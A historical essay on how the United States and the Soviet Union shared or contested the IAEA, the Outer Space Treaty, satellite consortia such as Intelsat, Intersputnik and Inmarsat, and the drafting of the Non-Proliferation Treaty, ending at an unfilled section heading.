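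Wadsworth (1956) wrote in *Report of the Chairman, United States Delegation to the Working Level Meeting* that the delegates adopted most provisions unanimously. The few divided votes usually went nine to three, with India, Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union in the minority. All twelve then approved the statute as a whole. The Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, had suggested this last vote so that the group could announce a unanimous result despite some governments' reservations on details.

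| Issue | What Moscow wanted | Twelve-nation draft |
|---|---|---|
| Control by the UN | Supervision by the General Assembly and Security Council | Reports to both, with security questions going to the Council |
| Permanent places on the Board | The Security Council's five permanent members, with Beijing representing China | The five most advanced nuclear states, which included the Soviet Union but not China |
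| Membership | Open to every state | Members of the UN or its specialized agencies first; others need approval |
| Budget | A fixed ceiling | No ceiling |
| Disputes | No compulsory role for the World Court | An ambiguous clause in place of an explicitly compulsory one |
| Sovereignty | Respect for states' sovereign rights | A clause to that effect, subject to the statute and to agreements with the agency |

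The hardest issue was the Board of Governors, which would make most of the agency's decisions by majority vote. The eight Western drafters had considered weighting votes by contributions but could not find a workable way to value the contributions. India eventually proposed a formula that combined technical standing with geography. It gave seats to the five most advanced nuclear states, the leading state in each region that those five did not cover, and two of a group of four smaller uranium producers that included Czechoslovakia and Poland. The Americans insisted on two more seats, which would bring the Board to 23 members, ten of them elected.

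Wadsworth told Washington that at least thirteen of the 23 Board members could be counted on to support the American position. The Soviets presumably knew they would be outnumbered, but they voted for the formula, which gave them a secure place on the Board but no veto. They reserved their position only on a seat for communist China.

The Soviet Union still had its most important protection, its veto in the Security Council. Under the statute, if a country broke its safeguards commitments, the Board would report it to the Security Council, where Moscow could block any sanctions. Baruch had tried to rule out such a veto. The agency could impose some penalties itself, such as recalling nuclear material, but these would mainly hurt countries that depended on its help.

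Safeguards caused the other serious dispute. The American text let the agency examine the design of a plant, require records and reports, and send inspectors with access at all times to the relevant places, data and people. These rules applied only to countries that received the agency's help or asked for its inspections. India, which hoped to build a large nuclear industry, objected most strongly. It wanted each country to negotiate its own terms and opposed controls on natural uranium. Its chief scientist, Homi Bhabha, later warned that "23 gentlemen in Vienna" would dominate the countries they assisted. The Soviet Union supported India on several points. It did not need the agency's aid, so it would not have to open its own plants to inspection, and it could present itself as a defender of poorer countries.

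### Private offers in New York

Eighty-two states met in New York on 20 September 1956 to complete the statute. Any change to the twelve-nation draft needed a two-thirds majority. Smith (1956) reported in *Observations on the IAEA Conference* that delegates voted on about sixty amendments and adopted half, but none that the United States opposed. According to Bechhoefer and Stein, a Soviet proposal to stop the agency from borrowing money lost by 49 to 9.

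In private, the Soviets treated the conference as something the two great powers could manage between themselves. Early on, they asked the Americans to support another East European seat on the commission preparing the agency's launch. In return, they offered not to press for changes to the statute, except for the record on points such as Chinese membership. Smith wrote that the Americans showed no interest. The Soviets held back anyway, then accused the Americans of breaking a bargain when the Americans did not support the extra seat. Near the end of the conference, the Soviets suggested that an American run the commission's staff with a Russian deputy.

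Both governments also wanted to defend the Board formula. Washington feared that reopening it would delay or wreck the conference, and Moscow wanted to protect the places reserved for Czechoslovakia and Poland. Smith described this as cooperation to advance opposing political interests. He complained that the Soviets had enjoyed a "free ride" and contributed nothing constructive to the final text. That is a little unfair, since Fischer credits them with the clause on reporting security questions to the Security Council.

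Safeguards again caused the sharpest argument, mainly over plutonium from projects the agency assisted. French and Swiss delegates worked out a compromise in which the agency gave up the power to approve each use of this plutonium, but countries had to deposit any surplus with it. India accepted this and dropped its objection to controls on natural uranium, though it called its change of mind probationary. The conference also adopted a proposal from Thailand that let any state ask the agency to inspect that state's own nuclear activities. Some delegates thought no sensible government would ask for this, but the clause later became part of the legal basis for inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

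The conference approved the statute on 23 October 1956, the day the Hungarian uprising began, and seventy states signed it three days later. The founding went ahead despite the Soviet intervention in Hungary, and the statute came into force in July 1957.

### Why a weak agency was acceptable

A state that joined the IAEA took on only one definite obligation, to pay a share of the agency's administrative costs. It did not have to supply nuclear material, accept inspectors or put its nuclear exports under the agency's supervision. Unlike the Baruch Plan, the IAEA's statute left all bombs and weapons plants under national control.

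The agency's weakness also suited Washington. Smith expected governments to do most of their nuclear business bilaterally, outside the agency, and they did. By the end of 1959 the United States had nuclear cooperation agreements with 42 countries. Congress preferred to choose its own partners, and importers usually found it simpler to deal directly with a supplier. The United States had offered the agency 5,000 kilograms of uranium-235, the Soviet Union 50 and Britain 20, but the agency received almost none of it and never became the international bank of nuclear material that Eisenhower had proposed.

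The National Security Archive, which has published many of the American records, says the Soviets joined despite "complete skepticism" that the agency would be effective. But membership had few drawbacks, and it gave them a permanent place in the main nuclear forum, contact with foreign scientists and an audience among developing countries. If the agency later became powerful, they would already be members.

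At the first General Conference in October 1957, the Soviet Union even accepted an American, the former congressman Sterling Cole, as Director General. The *Report of the United States Delegation to the First Meetings* (1958) conceded that the Soviets had won considerable credit by accepting the inevitable. The Soviets also hinted that they might want the post next.

### From obstruction to support for safeguards

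The IAEA could do little inspecting in its first few years. The Soviet Union and India resisted safeguards, which Soviet delegates called a spider's web with which capitalists would strangle nuclear progress in developing countries. The Board held 25 meetings on whether to hire the first safeguards staff. The agency began applying safeguards in 1959, to three tons of natural uranium that Canada had sold to Japan. In 1961 the Board approved a basic system that covered only smaller reactors.

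American policy also weakened the agency's inspections. In 1958 the United States agreed to let Euratom, the nuclear organization of six West European countries, check how its members used American supplies. This kept IAEA inspectors out of most of Western Europe until the late 1970s. The United States put European unity ahead of the agency it had created, despite Cole's angry objections.

Relations in Vienna were worst in 1961, when the General Conference chose Sigvard Eklund, a Swedish scientist backed by the West, as Director General by 46 votes to 16. The Soviet Union had wanted someone from a communist or friendly developing country. Its representative, Vasily Emelyanov, walked out and announced that he would not speak to Eklund or answer his letters. But the Soviet Union stayed in the agency and later supported Eklund's reappointment four times.

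In 1963 the Soviet Union reversed its policy and supported extending the agency's safeguards to large power reactors, most likely because it had become more worried about who might get the bomb next. France had tested one in 1960, and NATO was discussing a shared nuclear force that might give West Germany some access to nuclear weapons. Moscow had also helped China's nuclear programme without requiring inspections, then quarrelled with Beijing and withdrew its experts. China went on to test a bomb in 1964. The Cuban missile crisis had also given both superpowers a reason to look for agreement.

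The rules for the superpowers had not changed. Safeguards would restrain West Germany and other possible nuclear states without opening Soviet plants to inspection, so Moscow had little to lose by supporting them. The Board became much less combative. It had met 84 times in its first nine months, but within a few years it needed only two short sessions a year, plus brief meetings around the General Conference. Diplomats spoke of a "spirit of Vienna", and Fischer notes that others likened the agency to a joint superpower administration.

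### Cold War crises

The Soviet Union stayed in the IAEA through the crises over Berlin, Cuba, Czechoslovakia and Afghanistan. The United States, by contrast, suspended its participation for several months from September 1982, after the General Conference rejected Israel's credentials. In 1985, when relations were only starting to recover, the Soviet Union voluntarily opened some civilian plants to IAEA inspectors.

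The reactor explosion at Chernobyl in April 1986 was a harder test of Soviet cooperation, which proved useful but not fully candid, as it had with smallpox at the WHO. That August in Vienna, Soviet experts gave foreign specialists a long account of the accident. Within five months of the explosion, governments had adopted conventions on early warning and assistance in nuclear accidents. But the Soviet account put almost all the blame on the plant's operators. A later IAEA review gave more weight to faults in the reactor's design and found that information about them had not been passed on.

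The agency never drew nuclear material away from the American and Soviet arsenals, as Eisenhower had first wanted, and both grew enormously after 1957. It also had no role in China's early nuclear programme. The statute's membership rule kept the People's Republic out at the founding, and the United States defeated every attempt to seat it until 1971. The People's Republic did not join until 1984, twenty years after its first nuclear test.

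### Inspectors in a war zone

Russia inherited the Soviet seat and still held it when it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. Its troops occupied the Chernobyl site for five weeks. On 3 March the Board deplored the threat to Ukraine's nuclear sites by 26 votes to 2, with Russia and China against. Russia could not veto the resolution, but the Board had no power to make it withdraw. The next day Russian troops seized the Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest nuclear power station in Europe.

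The 1956 formula also helps explain why Russia stayed on the IAEA's Board after losing its elected seat on ICAO's Council in October 2022. The Board designates the most advanced nuclear states as members, and Russia plainly qualifies. But the Board can still replace such a state, as it did in 1977 when it gave apartheid South Africa's seat to Egypt on openly political grounds.

Rafael Grossi, the Director General, led a team across the front line to Zaporizhzhia in September 2022 and left experts there. By early 2023 the agency had staff at all of Ukraine's nuclear power plants and at Chernobyl. They report on shelling, cooling water and power supplies. All six reactors at Zaporizhzhia are shut down, but their fuel still needs cooling. After Russia accused Ukraine in October 2022 of preparing a radioactive "dirty bomb", inspectors visited three sites at Ukraine's request and found no sign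 of undeclared nuclear work.

The agency has also mediated between the two armies. In September 2025 Zaporizhzhia lost all outside electricity and ran its cooling systems on diesel generators for a month. The IAEA arranged local truces so that crews could repair the power lines, and in January 2026 it arranged another for work on a backup line. Russia and Ukraine both had reason to fear an accident, so they might have accepted some other mediator. But the IAEA already had the technical staff, and both governments were members. Its experts have sometimes had trouble reaching parts of the plant, and it cannot force Russia to return the plant to Ukraine or either army to stop fighting nearby.

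## Why did the rivals share space law but not a satellite system?

The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on 4 October 1957, three days after the IAEA's first General Conference opened in Vienna. Over the next two decades governments founded several bodies to deal with space, and the Soviet Union responded differently each time. It boycotted a UN committee in 1959, then returned and used it to negotiate a treaty with the United States. It stayed out of Intelsat, the American-led satellite consortium, and set up Intersputnik with its allies. In 1976 it helped found Inmarsat, which provided satellite links for ships, and took the third-largest share.

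Space law was easier to share because it mostly required the rivals to refrain from things they had no firm plans to do. A satellite system needed owners, managers and contractors, and in 1964 most of them would have been American.

### A committee with five empty chairs

In December 1958, the General Assembly created a temporary committee on the peaceful uses of outer space with eighteen members, only three of them from the Soviet bloc. According to a United Nations report, Moscow had proposed in November a preparatory group of eleven states: four from the Soviet bloc, the United States with Britain, France and Argentina, and three countries outside both alliances (India, Sweden and the United Arab Republic, then a union of Egypt and Syria). Neither side could have won a vote in that group without votes from the other three.

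*SPS International Agreements*, a study of the law on solar power satellites, records that the Soviets called the committee "one-sided and heavily weighted in favor of the Western powers". In February 1959 a British minister told Parliament that the Soviet, Polish and Czechoslovak delegates had refused to take part (Hansard (1959)). India and the United Arab Republic stayed away too, because they thought the committee could do nothing useful without the Soviet Union. Of the thirteen states that remained, only the United States had put a satellite into orbit.

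Washington then accepted a different membership. Late in 1959 the United States and the Soviet Union were among twelve sponsors of a draft resolution that followed the United Nations' *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee* (1959). In December the General Assembly set up a permanent committee of 24, adding Albania, Bulgaria, Hungary, Romania, Austria and Lebanon to the original eighteen members (Christol's *The International Law of Outer Space* reprints the resolution). This gave the Soviet bloc seven of the 24 seats, but it would still lose whenever the West and the neutrals voted together.

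The larger committee also stalled and did not meet until 27 November 1961, largely because the two sides could not agree on who would fill its posts and how it would make decisions. The American delegate, Francis Plimpton, called this "two years of dangerous stalemate".

The United Nations' *Verbatim Record of the Second Meeting* (1962) shows how the committee got past the impasse. On 19 March 1962 the Austrian chairman, Franz Matsch, announced that members had informally agreed to aim to conduct their work "without need for voting". Nobody objected when he asked. Members also re-elected Matsch, with a Romanian as vice-chairman and a Brazilian as rapporteur. By then the Assembly had added Chad, Mongolia, Morocco and Sierra Leone to the committee, bringing it to 28 members.

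Matsch's sentence stated an aim and did not formally give anyone a veto. In practice it meant that the majority would not outvote the Soviet Union, which mattered more to Moscow than four or five extra allied seats. It also slowed the committee's work. In December 1962 the Assembly noted "with regret" that the committee had made no recommendations on legal questions, although the Soviet Union, the United States, Britain and Egypt had all submitted drafts. A year later the Assembly adopted a declaration of legal principles, much of which went into the 1967 treaty.

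### Two drafts on the same day

Until 1963, the Soviet Union would not discuss keeping weapons out of space unless the United States also gave up its missile bases abroad. It dropped this condition after the partial test ban of August 1963, according to *Outer Space Treaty*, a short history from the Federation of American Scientists. That October, the UN General Assembly called on all states to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit. The resolution was not binding and included no way to verify compliance. The United States supported it because it thought its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit.

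President Lyndon Johnson proposed a space treaty on 7 May 1966. A Soviet probe had made the first soft landing on the Moon that February, and American officials wanted to rule out territorial claims before people arrived. *The Province of All Mankind*, a history of American space diplomacy, adds that Secretary of State Dean Rusk wanted to show that the superpowers could cooperate despite the war in Vietnam. Both governments submitted drafts on 16 June. The US ambassador to the United Nations sent the American draft with a letter asking for talks to begin on 12 July (Goldberg 1966).

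Goldberg later estimated that the two sides already agreed on 80 percent of the substance. Both had copied from the 1959 Antarctic Treaty and from UN resolutions they had voted for. The American draft covered only the Moon and other celestial bodies, while the Soviet one covered all of space. The Americans accepted the wider scope because it did not interfere with their plans.

The committee's legal subcommittee met fifteen times in Geneva between 12 July and 4 August, according to the United Nations' *Interim Report by the Chairman* (1966), and agreed on eight articles. Goldberg said in September that the Americans had left Geneva thinking only two substantive issues remained, access to installations on celestial bodies and reports on activities there (United Nations). He had underestimated a third issue, the tracking of spacecraft, which the Soviet delegate had raised in Geneva.

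The Americans wanted inspectors to have access to any installation on the Moon at any time. The Soviets accepted visits only if they were reciprocal and both sides had agreed on the dates in advance (United Nations). They argued that unannounced visitors could endanger a base and its crew, which was a reasonable concern on the Moon. The Americans saw this as another Soviet attempt to avoid inspection. They also feared that, under a reciprocal rule, Moscow might decline to inspect anyone else's base and then claim that nobody had a right to inspect its own.

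The tracking dispute was about ground stations. A spacecraft passes out of range of any one country, so the United States had arranged for stations in Australia, Brazil, Mexico, Japan and elsewhere. Moscow wanted a rule that a state granting such facilities to one party must grant them to all. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko complained that American "relatives" would otherwise shut out Soviet engineers. The rule would have obliged Australia, for instance, to admit a Soviet station because it had admitted an American one. The host countries objected strongly, and Rusk warned Gromyko on 22 September that the two superpowers might end up as the treaty's only signatories.

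By then the Americans had already abandoned open access, according to The Press' *Russian Demand On Space Shots* (1966), a New Zealand newspaper report of 17 September. It says the Soviet delegate, Platon Morozov, responded by calling tracking the "key" issue. Goldberg then offered a clause that would only require states to consider requests for tracking facilities. Gromyko told him to "show more imagination", but Moscow eventually accepted roughly what Goldberg had offered. *The Province of All Mankind* presents the outcome as a trade of access for tracking. If so, the Americans conceded first and waited weeks for the Soviets to do the same. The Soviets also had their own reason to retreat on tracking, because an equal-access rule might have entitled the United States to build stations on Soviet soil.

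The remaining dispute, over reports, ended in a weak duty to inform the UN and the public as far as is feasible and practicable.

Countries without space programmes had some influence on the treaty's text. Brazil got the principle that exploration should benefit all countries, whatever their level of development, moved from the preamble to the first article. India tried to extend the weapons ban to conventional arms but failed. Liberia's president, William Tubman, wanted to halt all space exploration for up to ten years, but no country with a space programme took up the proposal.

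Johnson announced agreement on the text of the Outer Space Treaty on 8 December 1966, and the General Assembly endorsed it on 19 December, according to the US State Department's *Editorial Note*. Governments signed the treaty in Washington, London and Moscow on 27 January 1967, and it took effect that October. The choice of three capitals allowed a government that Washington did not recognize, such as East Germany's, to join by signing in Moscow.

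### What the treaty bans, and who can check

Parties to the Outer Space Treaty may not station nuclear weapons or other weapons of mass destruction in orbit, on the Moon or other celestial bodies, or elsewhere in space. On celestial bodies, they may not build military bases, test any kind of weapon or hold military manoeuvres, and no state may claim territory there.

Space law still allows many military uses of space. A nuclear missile may cross space on its way to a target, since it never enters orbit. States may also put conventional weapons in orbit, develop weapons to destroy satellites, and use satellites for spying.

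The treaty's inspection rules apply only to celestial bodies, where the only things to inspect in 1967 were a few robotic landers. Nobody has a right to inspect satellites in orbit, where a hidden bomb would be more useful. Cyrus Vance, the US deputy secretary of defense, admitted to senators that the Soviet Union could put a small number of nuclear weapons in orbit without being caught. He argued that so few would not matter, because missiles on land and in submarines were more effective and cheaper. General Earle Wheeler, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, expected to need more spy satellites to watch for violations. The Senate approved the treaty by 88 votes to 0.

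A possible violation arose almost immediately. Two days before the signing, the Soviet Union had successfully tested a missile that could put a warhead into a partial orbit and bring it down on the United States from the south, behind the American warning radars. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara disclosed the weapon in November 1967 and said it did not break the treaty because it did not complete an orbit, though some officials at the State Department and NASA disagreed. The White House preferred not to accuse Moscow over a weapon it considered inaccurate and inferior to ordinary missiles. An accusation it could not prove would also have damaged the new treaty.

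The treaty made it much harder to revive some American air force officers' plans for bombs in orbit and bases on the Moon, although the historian Walter McDougall called it "all show and no substance" as a means of keeping weapons out of space. Neither government was going to give up anything it valued, and the treaty left both free to carry on with the satellites they wanted, so neither had much reason to leave.

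The lack of inspection has recently become more serious. In February 2024 American officials said Russia was developing a nuclear weapon to use against satellites. That April Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution reaffirming the duty not to put nuclear weapons in orbit. Moscow denies having such plans and remains a party to the treaty, but the treaty gives other governments no way to examine a suspicious Russian satellite.

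### Half a percent of Intelsat

Communications satellites raised questions of money and control that the treaty's negotiators had largely avoided. In the early 1960s the United States trailed the Soviet Union in large rockets but led in satellite communications. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States wanted a quick success in the space race and hoped to connect developing countries before the Soviet Union did. In 1962 Congress created Comsat, a private company, to set up a worldwide system with other countries. The United States, Western European countries, Canada, Japan and Australia founded Intelsat in August 1964, with Comsat as its manager.

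Members paid for the satellites and voted in proportion to how much they expected to use them. Negotiators estimated expected use from international telephone traffic, but they also counted calls between the American mainland and places such as Hawaii and Puerto Rico, which raised the American share. The CIA puts that share at 61 percent of the votes. Countries that joined later could hold at most 17 percent between them, and the founders' shares would shrink proportionally to make room. The American share therefore could not fall below 83 percent of 61, or about 50.6 percent. Forethought puts the initial American share at 60.1 percent, which fits less well with the minimum of 50.5 percent that it also reports.

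Fourteen kinds of important decision needed more than a majority. They required the American votes plus another 12.5 percent, and Canada, Australia and Japan together had only 8.5 percent, so some Europeans had to agree. But if the Europeans held out for 60 days, the requirement for budgets, contracts and launches fell to 8.5 percent, so they could delay those decisions but not block them permanently.

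With 0.5 percent of the vote, the Soviet Union could not have changed the outcome of any decision. Its share was so low because shares were based on expected telephone traffic, and few people telephoned abroad from the Soviet Union. This was a sensible way to divide the costs of a telephone system, but it left out the ability to launch satellites, in which only the Soviet Union rivalled the United States.

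Soviet officials had two other main objections. They saw Intelsat's goal of a single global commercial system as hostile to networks like their own, and the founding agreements did discourage members from setting up separate international systems. They also objected that members had to belong to the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a requirement that kept out communist China and some Soviet allies.

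Western European governments also disliked the terms. They considered threatening to build a rival system but realized they lacked the technology, so they accepted the best deal they could get, which included a promise to renegotiate within a few years. The Soviet Union did not have to settle because it could build its own satellites. It launched a communications satellite called Molniya in April 1965, the same month that Intelsat's first satellite went up.

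The renegotiated agreements took effect in 1973. They capped the American vote at 40 percent, moved management from Comsat to Intelsat itself over several years, and created a procedure for approving separate systems. These changes partly met the Soviet complaints about votes and rival networks, but by then Moscow had founded its own organization.

### Equality under Soviet rockets

The Soviet Union showed its allies a draft for Intersputnik in 1967 and published a revised proposal through the UN in August 1968, in time for a conference on space in Vienna. Its main attraction was equal voting, but that same month Soviet-led armies invaded Czechoslovakia, one of the proposal's co-sponsors. The Soviet Union, six East European allies, Cuba and Mongolia signed the final agreement in Moscow in November 1971.

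Smaller members had other protections besides equal voting. Under the *Agreement on the Establishment of the Intersputnik International System* (1971), the governing board tries to reach unanimity and otherwise decides by a two-thirds vote. A member that votes against a decision and puts its reservations in writing is not bound by it. The director-general and the deputy must come from different countries. Any government that accepts the organization's goals may join, even if it does not belong to the International Telecommunication Union.

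Other articles of the agreement show that the Soviet Union was in charge. The headquarters would be in Moscow. Members would use channels on Soviet satellites for free until the end of 1973 and rent them afterwards. Members with "appropriate facilities" would launch any satellites that the organization bought, and only the Soviet Union had such facilities.

Intersputnik also started far behind. In May 1972 it had nine members to Intelsat's 83. Intelsat had seven working satellites and more than fifty ground stations, while the Soviet Union was still testing the satellite that Intersputnik would use.

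The Soviet choice of orbit made it harder for Intersputnik to catch up. A satellite about 36,000 kilometres above the equator matches the Earth's rotation, so it appears stationary and can serve a third of the globe, though it serves the far north badly. Molniya satellites followed an elongated orbit that kept them high over the northern hemisphere for hours at a time. This suited the Soviet Union and could reach Cuba, but it gave poor coverage of South America and much of Africa and Asia, where Intersputnik would have had to look for new members. The CIA expected Intersputnik to be a regional network, useful mainly for exchanging television programmes and for Warsaw Pact military communications.

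### One hot line, two systems

In September 1971, while Moscow was preparing Intersputnik, it agreed to rely on Intelsat for one of its most sensitive connections, the hot line to Washington. The two governments had set up the hot line after the Cuban missile crisis as a teleprinter link that ran through cables and radio stations in other countries, and they now agreed to add satellite circuits.

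Each government would use both systems. The Soviet Union would build a ground station for Intelsat's satellites over the Atlantic, and the United States would build one for Molniya. If one system failed, the other could still carry messages, and neither government had to depend entirely on its rival's equipment. The negotiators worded the agreement so that Moscow could use Intelsat's satellites without dealing formally with Intelsat. The satellite circuits came into service in January 1978.

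Soviet officials also asked whether they could use their new station's spare capacity for commercial traffic, and what Intelsat's policy was on customers who were not members. It turned out that the Soviet Union could use the network without joining. *INTELSAT*, which draws on a 1989 US Senate study, describes it as a "non-owner user" that sent observers to Intelsat's meetings. In 1985 the Soviet Union signed a memorandum with Intelsat on making more use of the network. Intelsat officials expected it to become a member, but by 1989 it had not.

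Moscow was later reluctant to join Intelsat because membership had become less useful. It could rent circuits on Intelsat's satellites when it wanted them, and it would still have had few votes as a member. The Soviet objections of 1964 can't fully explain this later reluctance, since Intelsat had relaxed some of its rules.

### Why ships were different

The Inmarsat talks show that the two rivals could also share a satellite system. Ships far from land still depended on crowded, unreliable radio frequencies, and a ship in distress needs help from whoever is nearest. The UN's shipping agency, to which the Soviet Union already belonged, called a conference in London in 1975. Delegates adopted the *Convention on the International Maritime Satellite Organization* on 3 September 1976, and it came into force in July 1979.

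Inmarsat weighted votes by investment, as Intelsat did, and each member's investment would later be based on its use of the system. But Inmarsat served ships, and the Soviet Union had large merchant and fishing fleets. The initial investment shares were 17 percent for the United States, 12 for Britain, 11 for the Soviet Union, 9.5 for Norway and 8.45 for Japan. The Soviet share was 22 times what it would have been under Intelsat's formula. Bargaining and willingness to pay must also have affected the shares, because Liberia, where foreign owners had registered the world's largest merchant fleet, took only 0.1 percent.

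The voting rules kept any one country from dominating. A Council of 22 members ran the organization, with 18 representing the largest investors and four elected to balance the regions. If the Council could not agree unanimously, an important decision needed a majority of its members, and that majority had to hold two-thirds of the votes. No member could normally cast more than 25 percent of the votes, however much it used the system. The United States and Britain together held 29 percent, which was not enough to block a decision by voting share alone. The Soviet Union, Poland, East Germany, Bulgaria and Cuba could not do so either, since together they held less than 14 percent.

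Each state had one vote in the Assembly, which reviewed general policy. The Soviet share also covered Ukraine and Byelorussia, so Moscow could expect three votes, as in the UN.

| | Intelsat, 1964 | Intersputnik, 1971 | Inmarsat, 1976 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who led the founding | United States | Soviet Union | UN shipping agency |
| Votes on the main board | By expected use | One per member | By investment |
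| American share | 61 percent | Not a member | 17 percent |
| Soviet share | 0.5 percent, if it had joined | One vote in nine | 11 percent |
| Separate systems | Discouraged | Cooperation with them foreseen | Allowed after consultation |

Other clauses dealt with the differences between a capitalist and a communist economy. Each government could invest in Inmarsat itself or name an organization, "public or private", to do so, so the United States could name Comsat, a private company, and the Soviet Union could name a state enterprise. Inmarsat had to buy satellites and services through open international tenders and choose the bids with the best combination of quality, price and delivery time. American companies could expect to win many of the contracts, but no country had a right to them.

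A member that planned its own maritime satellites had to notify Inmarsat, which could only give a non-binding opinion. Military and existing systems did not even require notification. Moscow therefore did not have to accept anything like the single-system goal it had objected to in 1964.

Open tenders helped the Soviet space industry less than the text suggests. In the 1980s Moscow offered its Proton rocket for Inmarsat launches, but American export controls barred shipping satellites with American parts to a Soviet launch site. A Proton did not launch an Inmarsat satellite until 1996.

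Several things had changed since 1964, so it is hard to say which mattered most. US-Soviet relations were better, the American technological lead was smaller, and a UN agency had called the conference. Safety at sea also gave each side a reason to want the other's ships connected. But relations were already improving in 1971, when Moscow founded Intersputnik, so détente cannot be the whole explanation. The treaty met the main Soviet complaints about Intelsat by giving Moscow a substantial share, leaving no member dominant and allowing members to run other systems.

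East-West relations worsened soon after Inmarsat was founded. Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan five months after the Inmarsat convention came into force, and service began in February 1982, two months after Poland declared martial law. The Soviet Union remained a member and paid its share. Inmarsat leased some of its capacity in those years on Intelsat satellites, so Moscow was helping to pay for equipment owned by the consortium it had refused to join.

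### From treaty organizations to companies

Competition did more than the Cold War to end the intergovernmental satellite systems. Intelsat faced regional satellite networks in the 1980s, and undersea fibre-optic cables took much of its telephone traffic in the 1990s. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States also had less political reason to support Intelsat. Its members privatized it in 2001, and the Luxembourg satellite operator SES bought it in 2025.

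Inmarsat became a company in 1999, two years before Intelsat did, and the American operator Viasat bought it in 2023. A small intergovernmental body still oversees the distress service for ships.

Intersputnik added a few friendly states, such as Vietnam and Afghanistan, but remained much smaller than Intelsat. It continued after the Soviet bloc collapsed by selling satellite capacity commercially, and it still has its headquarters in Moscow. In 1997 it formed a joint venture with Lockheed Martin, an American arms and aerospace company, and a Russian Proton rocket launched the venture's first satellite in 1999.

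The UN space committee, which could not meet in 1960, now has 104 members and still works by consensus. It has not repeated the success of the 1967 Outer Space Treaty. The committee completed an agreement on the Moon in 1979, but the United States and the Soviet Union both refused to join, partly because they wanted to keep the right to exploit resources there.

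## How did the two rivals write the Non-Proliferation Treaty together?

In the autumn of 1966, while American and Soviet diplomats were finishing the Outer Space Treaty, a few of them were also meeting in a New York hotel to draft the Non-Proliferation Treaty. This treaty was harder to draft because it concerned the nuclear weapons that both countries already had in Europe. The two sides agreed on its core before they showed it to most other governments.

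The treaty is an unequal bargain. Only countries that had exploded a nuclear device before 1967 count as nuclear-weapon states: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. They promise not to give nuclear weapons to anyone or help other countries make them. All other members promise not to make or acquire them, and accept inspections by the IAEA. In return, they get a right to civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers will negotiate on disarmament.

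### The fleet that Moscow would not accept

By 1963 both superpowers expected the bomb to spread. That March, President Kennedy said a president in the 1970s might face as many as 25 nuclear-armed countries. The Soviet government worried most about West Germany, which had a large army and strong industry but no nuclear weapons.

The United States already kept nuclear warheads in West Germany and other allied countries. Allied forces trained to deliver them, but only the American president could authorize their use. In December 1960 the United States proposed going further with a NATO Multilateral Force. By 1963 the plan was for surface ships armed with nuclear missiles and crewed by several NATO countries, with the United States keeping a veto over firing.

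American supporters of the force thought that a share in it would keep West Germany from wanting its own bomb, but Soviet officials thought it would bring a West German bomb closer. *The NPT and the Origins of NATO's Nuclear Sharing Arrangements* (Alberque, 2017) reports that the Soviet ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, warned that West Germany would first try to replace unanimity with majority voting and so remove the American veto.

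Khrushchev was briefly prepared to take the risk. In October 1963 he told his allies that he would not oppose NATO's nuclear arrangements if a treaty restrained West Germany. Poland's leader, Władysław Gomułka, accused him of caring more about stopping a Chinese bomb than a German one, according to the Wilson Center's *If one tightens the screw to the limit*, an essay based on Soviet documents. East Germany objected too, and Moscow then insisted that any treaty ban a shared force.

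Many in NATO also disliked the plan. France opposed it, Britain proposed a different force, and only West Germany really wanted it. In December 1964 President Johnson stopped pressing the allies to agree and leaked his own classified instructions to a newspaper so that Moscow would notice. Six months later Defense Secretary Robert McNamara suggested letting allies take part in nuclear planning instead. American officials called this the "software" solution, as opposed to the "hardware" of a fleet.

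### From rival drafts to one sentence

The formal negotiations took place in Geneva, in a disarmament committee with the United States and the Soviet Union as permanent co-chairs. The committee had five Western members, five from the Soviet bloc and eight from outside both alliances, though France, one of the Western five, never took its seat.

The United States submitted a draft in August 1965 that banned putting nuclear weapons under the "national control" of a non-nuclear state. This would have allowed the fleet, since no single country would have controlled it. The Soviet draft of September denied non-nuclear states any right to take part in the ownership, control or use of nuclear weapons. American officials thought this would outlaw NATO's existing nuclear arrangements. In October one of them, Spurgeon Keeny, thought Moscow might drop its objection to those arrangements if Washington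 gave up the fleet.

It took the two governments another year to make that trade. In July 1966 Adrian Fisher, a senior American arms-control official, offered the Soviet delegate, Alexei Roshchin, a simpler text "on a personal basis", so that neither government would have to stand by what was said. The text deliberately left out transfers to groups of states. Timerbaev, a Soviet negotiator, writes in *Russia and Nuclear Nonproliferation, 1945-1968* (1999) that Fisher had instructions not to explain the omission, only to see how Roshchin reacted. Roshchin noticed it and said the text could not serve as a basis for negotiations.

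Secretary of State Dean Rusk and Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko took over the talks in New York on 22 September. They agreed to set up a joint drafting group, but the next day the Soviet delegation publicly accused the United States of leaving loopholes for West Germany. Rusk complained sharply when he met Gromyko again on the 24th. Gromyko then conceded that the treaty would list only what it prohibited, would cover warheads but not the aircraft and missiles that carry them, and would not ban consultation within alliances. Two days later the West German chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, told Johnson that nobody expected a hardware solution any longer.

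The drafting group usually met in the American delegation leader's room at the Waldorf-Astoria and worked almost entirely in English. Timerbaev says the Soviets gave up their claim to equal use of Russian to save time. By the end of September the group had a text that banned transfers to non-nuclear states, whether individually or "collectively with other members of a military alliance". Johnson and his advisers rejected it at Camp David because it named alliances. According to Timerbaev, Leonard Meeker, the State Department's legal adviser, solved the problem with wording that banned transfers "to any recipient whatsoever". Gromyko recommended this wording to Moscow on 12 October, and the two delegations settled Articles I and II in December.

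| Text | Transfers it banned | Shared NATO fleet | Existing NATO arrangements |
|---|---|---|---|
| American draft, August 1965 | Into a non-nuclear state's national control | Allowed | Allowed |
| Soviet draft, September 1965 | Any share in ownership, control or use | Banned | Banned, as American officials read it |
| Working text, September 1966 | To non-nuclear states, alone or through an alliance | Banned | Not mentioned |
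| Agreed text, December 1966 | "To any recipient whatsoever" | Banned if it owned or controlled the warheads | Not mentioned |

The final wording gave Moscow its ban without singling out NATO or West Germany. In *Working with the Adversary*, McDonnell (2023) considers the compromise on NATO the critical agreement that opened the way to the treaty. The compromise largely preserved the existing situation in Europe, so neither side had to give up weapons or plans that it still valued. Johnson had already lost interest in the fleet, and the Soviet Union did not intend to share its weapons with Poland or East Germany.

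### What did Moscow agree to?

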